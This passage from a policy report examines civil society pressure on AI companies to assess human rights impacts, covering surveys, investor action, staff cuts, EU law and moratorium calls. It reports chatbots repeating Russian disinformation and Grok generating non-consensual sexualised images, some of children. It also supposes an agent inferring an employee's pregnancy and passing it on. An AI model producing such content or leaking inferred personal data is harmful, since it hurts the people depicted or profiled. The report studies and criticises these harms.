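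### Surveys of companies and investors

In December 2023, BHRC questioned a much larger group about the war in Gaza, inviting 104 technology companies that operated or provided services in Israel or the Occupied Palestinian Territory to describe their heightened due diligence. Only four answered, a response rate that BHRC's *What tech companies have to say about their human rights due diligence* calls unprecedented in the organization's history. Computer Weekly identified the four as Ericsson, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, TikTok and Meta, but reported that BHRC had contacted 115 companies. The survey covered the whole technology sector, so it is only weak evidence about AI developers.

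In a more direct example, BHRC asked AI companies to respond to an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each and found that they repeated false Russian narratives in 181 of 570 cases, 29 of them with a disclaimer. *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that BHRC invited ten companies to respond, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and that none did.

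Some of the companies that BHRC asked about Gaza may have feared that a careful answer would expose them to lawsuits or anger a government customer. Companies that have not explained themselves elsewhere still fall short of Principle 21.

BHRC and Amnesty's US branch had also tried to reach AI start-ups through their investors. In 2023 they surveyed the ten largest venture capital funds and two largest start-up accelerators investing in generative AI. BHRC's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that hardly any were taking steps to safeguard human rights. Approaching investors made sense because they can make due diligence a condition of funding while a company is still small and has few users. BHRC later asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft about their own investments in generative AI, and published the outcome under the title *Big Tech remains silent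 about applying a human rights approach*.

### Access Now's requests to the 14 ranked companies

After the 2025 RDR Index, Access Now wrote to all 14 companies with recommendations drawn from the results. Five of the requests concerned human rights assessments:

- Microsoft and Alphabet should regularly assess their enforcement of their own rules, their targeted advertising and their algorithmic systems.
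- Samsung should show evidence of basic due diligence beyond its review of data privacy risks, and extend it to the same three areas.
- Tencent should add assessments in those areas, including of algorithmic systems other than AI.
- X should assess the risks its operations and services pose to freedom of expression, privacy and non-discrimination.

Requests to other companies focused more on each company's own weaknesses. Access Now, for example, asked ByteDance to let TikTok users control whether the company trains models on their data.

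By 20 October 2025, Meta and Microsoft had replied, but Samsung, Alphabet, Tencent and X had not. Meta responded to a request about remedy by describing the options users already have and explaining that encrypted services present different challenges from public platforms. It also offered to continue the discussion. Microsoft gave a detailed account of its assessments and said that a third party was reviewing which human rights were most at risk in its supply chain, operations and products. It promised to share a summary.

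### Grok's sexualised images

Human Rights Watch's demands on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, respond to harm that had already occurred. On 24 December 2025, Musk encouraged people to try a new image-editing feature in xAI's Grok chatbot. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) reports that Grok generated about 4.4 million images on X over nine days, nearly half of which contained sexualised imagery of women. Users could make Grok "undress" real people without their consent, and some of the images showed children.

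xAI's terms of service already prohibited sexualising children and violating people's privacy. A researcher who read only the terms would have found a reasonable policy, but it made little difference to what Grok produced. xAI also had a much closer connection to the harm than a company whose customer misuses a general tool, because its own system made the images and the company promoted the feature.

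On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Five days later it pledged to stop all users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and to restrict the generation of such images where they are illegal. Human Rights Watch called this insufficient. It wants AI companies to reduce the risk of harm from their products and to consider withdrawing any product whose harm they cannot mitigate. It also wants governments to require rigorous audits of image generators and technical measures that block attempts to create sexually abusive images. xAI did not respond to Human Rights Watch's request for comment.

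## Has the pressure worked, and is due diligence enough?

Some companies have changed what they disclose, and a few have changed what they do, but it is hard to show that civil society groups caused this, even when a company reports the kind of assessment they ask for. Microsoft, for example, told Amnesty International in May 2026 that between September 2024 and April 2025 an independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI products, from development to use.

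In June 2023, Amnesty International called on generative AI developers to start due diligence and RDR published its preliminary standards, so the timing allows for some influence. But Microsoft had publicly endorsed the UNGPs, and the EU's AI Act came into force a month before the assessment began, either of which could explain the decision just as well.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has published the results. Amnesty's summary of the company's reply doesn't mention publication. In early 2026, months after the assessment ended, the World Benchmarking Alliance reported that none of the major technology companies it had studied disclosed the results of their impact assessments. Microsoft's were probably not public then, though it may have released them since. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell what the firm found or whether Microsoft changed a product because of it.

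The clearest change in a company's conduct was Microsoft's decision to disable services for an Israeli military unit. That decision followed a newspaper investigation, and the groups' letters came afterwards.

### Pressure from investors

RDR's scores carry some commercial weight because investors use them. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing New Evidence of Backsliding by Tech Companies, Investors Reiterate Call* (2025) describes several years of talks with 21 technology companies, in which the alliance, whose members manage nearly $12 trillion, used the RDR Index among other sources. The ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds, which has coordinated a similar group since 2023, also uses the index to follow companies' progress. These are large funds, but the $12 trillion total is a poor guide to how much of any AI company they own or whether they would sell.

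The results so far look modest. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights said US companies were still taking a "business as usual" approach to due diligence. It credited regulatory pressure for the Chinese companies' gains in transparency, even though investors had an interest in crediting themselves. Zhang credited both regulators and investors. RDR provided the benchmark, and Alibaba and Baidu engaged with it, but the strongest incentives to improve seem to have come from elsewhere.

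Shareholders can also propose that a company assess the human rights impact of its AI, and put the proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory in the US. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders control most of the votes, so a proposal can fail even when most other shareholders support it.

In November 2025 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped ruling on whether companies could leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. A company now only has to state that it has a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal. BHRC's *Retreat or respect?*, published in June 2026, cites an investor coalition's count of 37 challenges to environmental, social and governance proposals in 2026, about as many as in earlier years, although investors had feared that many proposals would disappear. The coalition accused Amazon and Dell of using weak arguments to exclude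 proposals. Shareholders sued six companies over exclusions, and three of the cases have settled.

These figures cover proposals on many subjects, and BHRC reported no votes on AI impact assessments. They show that investors can still ask for an assessment, but not that many shareholders want one. The analysis's only voting result is from 2025, when about 98% of shares were voted to keep companies' diversity programmes. Keeping an existing policy is also easier to support than paying for a new assessment.

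### Cuts to human rights staff

Some companies have meanwhile been cutting the staff who would carry out due diligence. In April 2026 BHRC surveyed 85 people who had left or lost a human rights post since November 2024. Thirty-two had worked inside companies, 11 of them at US companies, and most of the 32 said the company had eliminated their position. Another 26 came from consultancies, which companies often hire to carry out impact assessments, and several of them described a lack of clients.

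The survey cannot show how common such losses are, because BHRC asked only people who had left. It also covered many industries. BHRC put separate questions to 54 large US companies, of which 13 answered:

| Since November 2024 | Increased or unchanged | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights staff | 8 | 5 |
| Human rights budget | 10 | 3 |

One company had cut its budget by 40%. Companies that had made deep cuts may have been less willing to reply, so the table could understate the cuts.

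Forty of the 85 gave the political or regulatory environment outside the US as a reason, especially the weakening of the EU's due diligence directive. Cost-cutting came second with 38, and respondents could give several reasons. If companies cut posts when a law weakens, they had probably kept some of those posts because they expected the law. This suggests that regulation is more powerful than public pressure alone, although the two are connected, since human rights groups campaigned for due diligence laws.

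### Do scores reward paperwork?

A company can raise its RDR score by writing better policies, whether or not its products improve. BHRC found that US companies had mostly kept their human rights policies, even as some reduced the teams that apply them. A person laid off by a US technology company described the new approach as "More compliance, less 'go beyond'". An index based on published policies could miss this change.

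The best argument for published policies is that outsiders can check a company's conduct against them. Anyone could compare xAI's terms of service with the images Grok produced because the terms were public. RDR also detected X's retreat when the company stopped publishing transparency reports. But somebody still has to investigate what a company does, and a high score may make that seem less urgent.

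RDR could reduce the problem by giving companies credit for evidence that their assessments affect decisions, such as a delayed launch or a cancelled contract. Staff numbers would help less. One company told BHRC that its engineers also watch for human rights risks. If so, a small specialist team might be enough, but an outsider would struggle to check that. Thirteen technology companies are working on guidance for measuring human rights performance, but they have an incentive to choose measures on which they do well.

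### Agents that change after the assessment

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, often with little supervision. Suppose an employee lets an agent read her calendar so that it can book meetings. Her employer later connects it to her email and personnel records. The agent could then infer from clinic appointments that she is pregnant and pass this to another agent that allocates projects. An assessment at launch would have covered only the agent's use for booking meetings.

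Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, reports on a Global Network Initiative discussion in which Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued that consent given at the start may not cover what an AI agent later does with someone's data, and that people may struggle to identify or contest the resulting harm. Memory makes this worse because an agent can combine scattered details into a profile. Yang cites research in which language models inferred location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy.

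Wisniak proposes assessing particular uses of a system and repeating the assessment throughout the system's life. Using one to book a haircut needs far less scrutiny than using one for immigration enforcement, where an agency might combine predictions about whom to target, biometric matching and case management in one highly autonomous system. The people affected would have little power to object.

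This answers the objection well and is consistent with the UNGPs, which already call for new assessments before major changes and at intervals afterwards. A company could reassess an agent whenever it gains a new tool, source of data or type of user. Memory is harder because it accumulates gradually, so the company would also need to monitor the agent in use. A developer may not know which tools its customers have connected. All this takes staff, so the cuts matter more for agents than for products that change only when the company updates them.

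### Do safety frameworks already cover the risks?

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. This work is quite different from a human rights assessment, as OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework shows, although a developer could argue that a separate assessment would duplicate it.

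| | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Assessment under the UNGPs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What the model can do | What could happen to particular people |
| Main subjects | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | All internationally recognised rights |
| Threshold for severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Grave, widespread or hard to reverse; any one can be enough |
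| Typical response | Safeguards before release or further development | Prevention, pressure on business partners, remedy |

A hiring tool that screens out women would never reach OpenAI's threshold, however many employers used it. OpenAI deals with bias and privacy under other policies, but the framework's narrow scope means that it cannot replace a human rights assessment.

The reverse is also true. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the victims would lose their right to life, but consulting job applicants would not reveal that danger, so specialists have to test the model. A sensible developer would do both and compare the results, because a safeguard against one harm can cause another. For example, monitoring every conversation for signs of an attack affects users' privacy.

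### What the law requires

The UNGPs have no penalties, and companies can drop voluntary commitments when they become expensive. Even the UN human rights chief, whose office promotes the UNGPs, has demanded binding rules for the most advanced models, according to Channel Africa's *UN Rights Chief demands binding controls on frontier AI*. Binding due diligence can work. BHRC reports that French courts found the cosmetics group Yves Rocher liable under France's due diligence law for harm connected with its business in Turkey, making it the first French company to lose such a case over abuses abroad.

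The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive was meant to extend similar duties across Europe. In December 2025, legislators agreed to limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with over that turnover within the EU. These companies have to comply from July 2029. Legislators also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so people seeking compensation will depend on national law.

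The directive applies to the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Whether it applies to a specialist developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the developer's European sales. The more serious gap is that the directive leaves out customers. It covers a company's own operations, subsidiaries and suppliers, but on the sales side it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store products for the company. A developer would probably not have to examine how an employer uses a hiring tool built on its model, although it would be expected to under the UNGPs.

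The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment has the opposite gap, because it applies to certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems and not to developers as such. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do one. An ordinary private employer does not have to, even though the Act classes hiring tools as high-risk.

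The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage the risks to fundamental rights, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks, including risks to rights. These duties come closest to binding due diligence for a foundation model, but they are narrower than the UNGPs and put much less emphasis on remedy.

In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, Access Now, Amnesty and other organisations also asked the EU institutions to reject the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, partly because they thought it would weaken protections in high-risk medical AI. In the package, the European Commission had also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027.

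### Assess, ban or pause?

The groups disagree about how much to ask for. RDR wants standards that companies can meet, so it lets a company earn credit for explaining why the provider of its foundation model could not get people's consent. Amnesty International wants governments to ban standalone systems built on unlawful scraping. In 2023 it put due diligence first among three early steps for generative AI. It still supports assessment and now wants governments to make it compulsory before release, but it no longer treats assessment as enough for these systems.

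RDR's approach risks accepting a practice because it is common. Amnesty's approach gives developers little reward for partial improvements, such as removing more personal data before training. Amnesty would reply that mass scraping is a choice, but the small specialised models it suggests would not replace a general-purpose chatbot.

An honest due diligence assessment could lead a company to withdraw a product, because under the UNGPs a company should stop harm that it causes. It is unclear whether a company would ever reach that conclusion about the product that earns most of its revenue. If it would not, somebody else has to decide.

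A wider coalition made the most drastic demand on 29 September 2026. It called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, which it defined as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) contains the text. The signatories want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of these models and negotiate a binding international agreement. They also want companies to stop deploying them, which would apparently affect products already in use. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

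- independent assessment and certification before release, with effective means of containing a model and shutting it down
- disclosure of spending on development and safety, serious incidents, failed tests and corrective action
- mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
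- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation, signed the call alongside other members of IFEX, an international network of free expression groups. BHRC published the call in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* and ran an opinion piece, *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, the next day. Neither shows that BHRC endorsed the moratorium, because it regularly publishes other organisations' statements and opinion pieces do not necessarily represent the publisher's view. It is unclear whether any of the five groups signed.

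The moratorium's main advantage over voluntary due diligence is that it would remove a company's power to decide whether its own product is safe enough. But the definition of frontier AI has no technical threshold, so governments would have to decide which models it covers. The conditions also depend on international standards and regulators that could take years to establish, and a country that refused to take part could continue development.

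Three days later, 80 organisations and experts endorsed a very different approach in an open letter, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*. The organiser was MAP-AI, a joint project of a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies. The signatories ask leading AI companies to adopt the UNGPs or apply them more fully. They prefer several connected initiatives to one comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. They also want governments to keep AI rules narrow and subject to due process.

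The concern about government power is reasonable because some governments use AI for surveillance and censorship, and authority to halt a model could also give them influence over what it is allowed to output. But companies' compliance with the letter's request is voluntary, as it is with the UNGPs. The signatories also insist that new concern about advanced AI should not displace attention to harms people already experience, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers who label data.

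By November the letter had 84 signatories, mostly based outside Europe and North America. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares it with three other recent letters, including one to the US government from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, found that all four supported independent oversight but shared few signatories. The comparison did not include the moratorium call, whose signatories also want independent oversight. They would make it a condition of developing frontier AI, whereas the October signatories would build it up while development continues.
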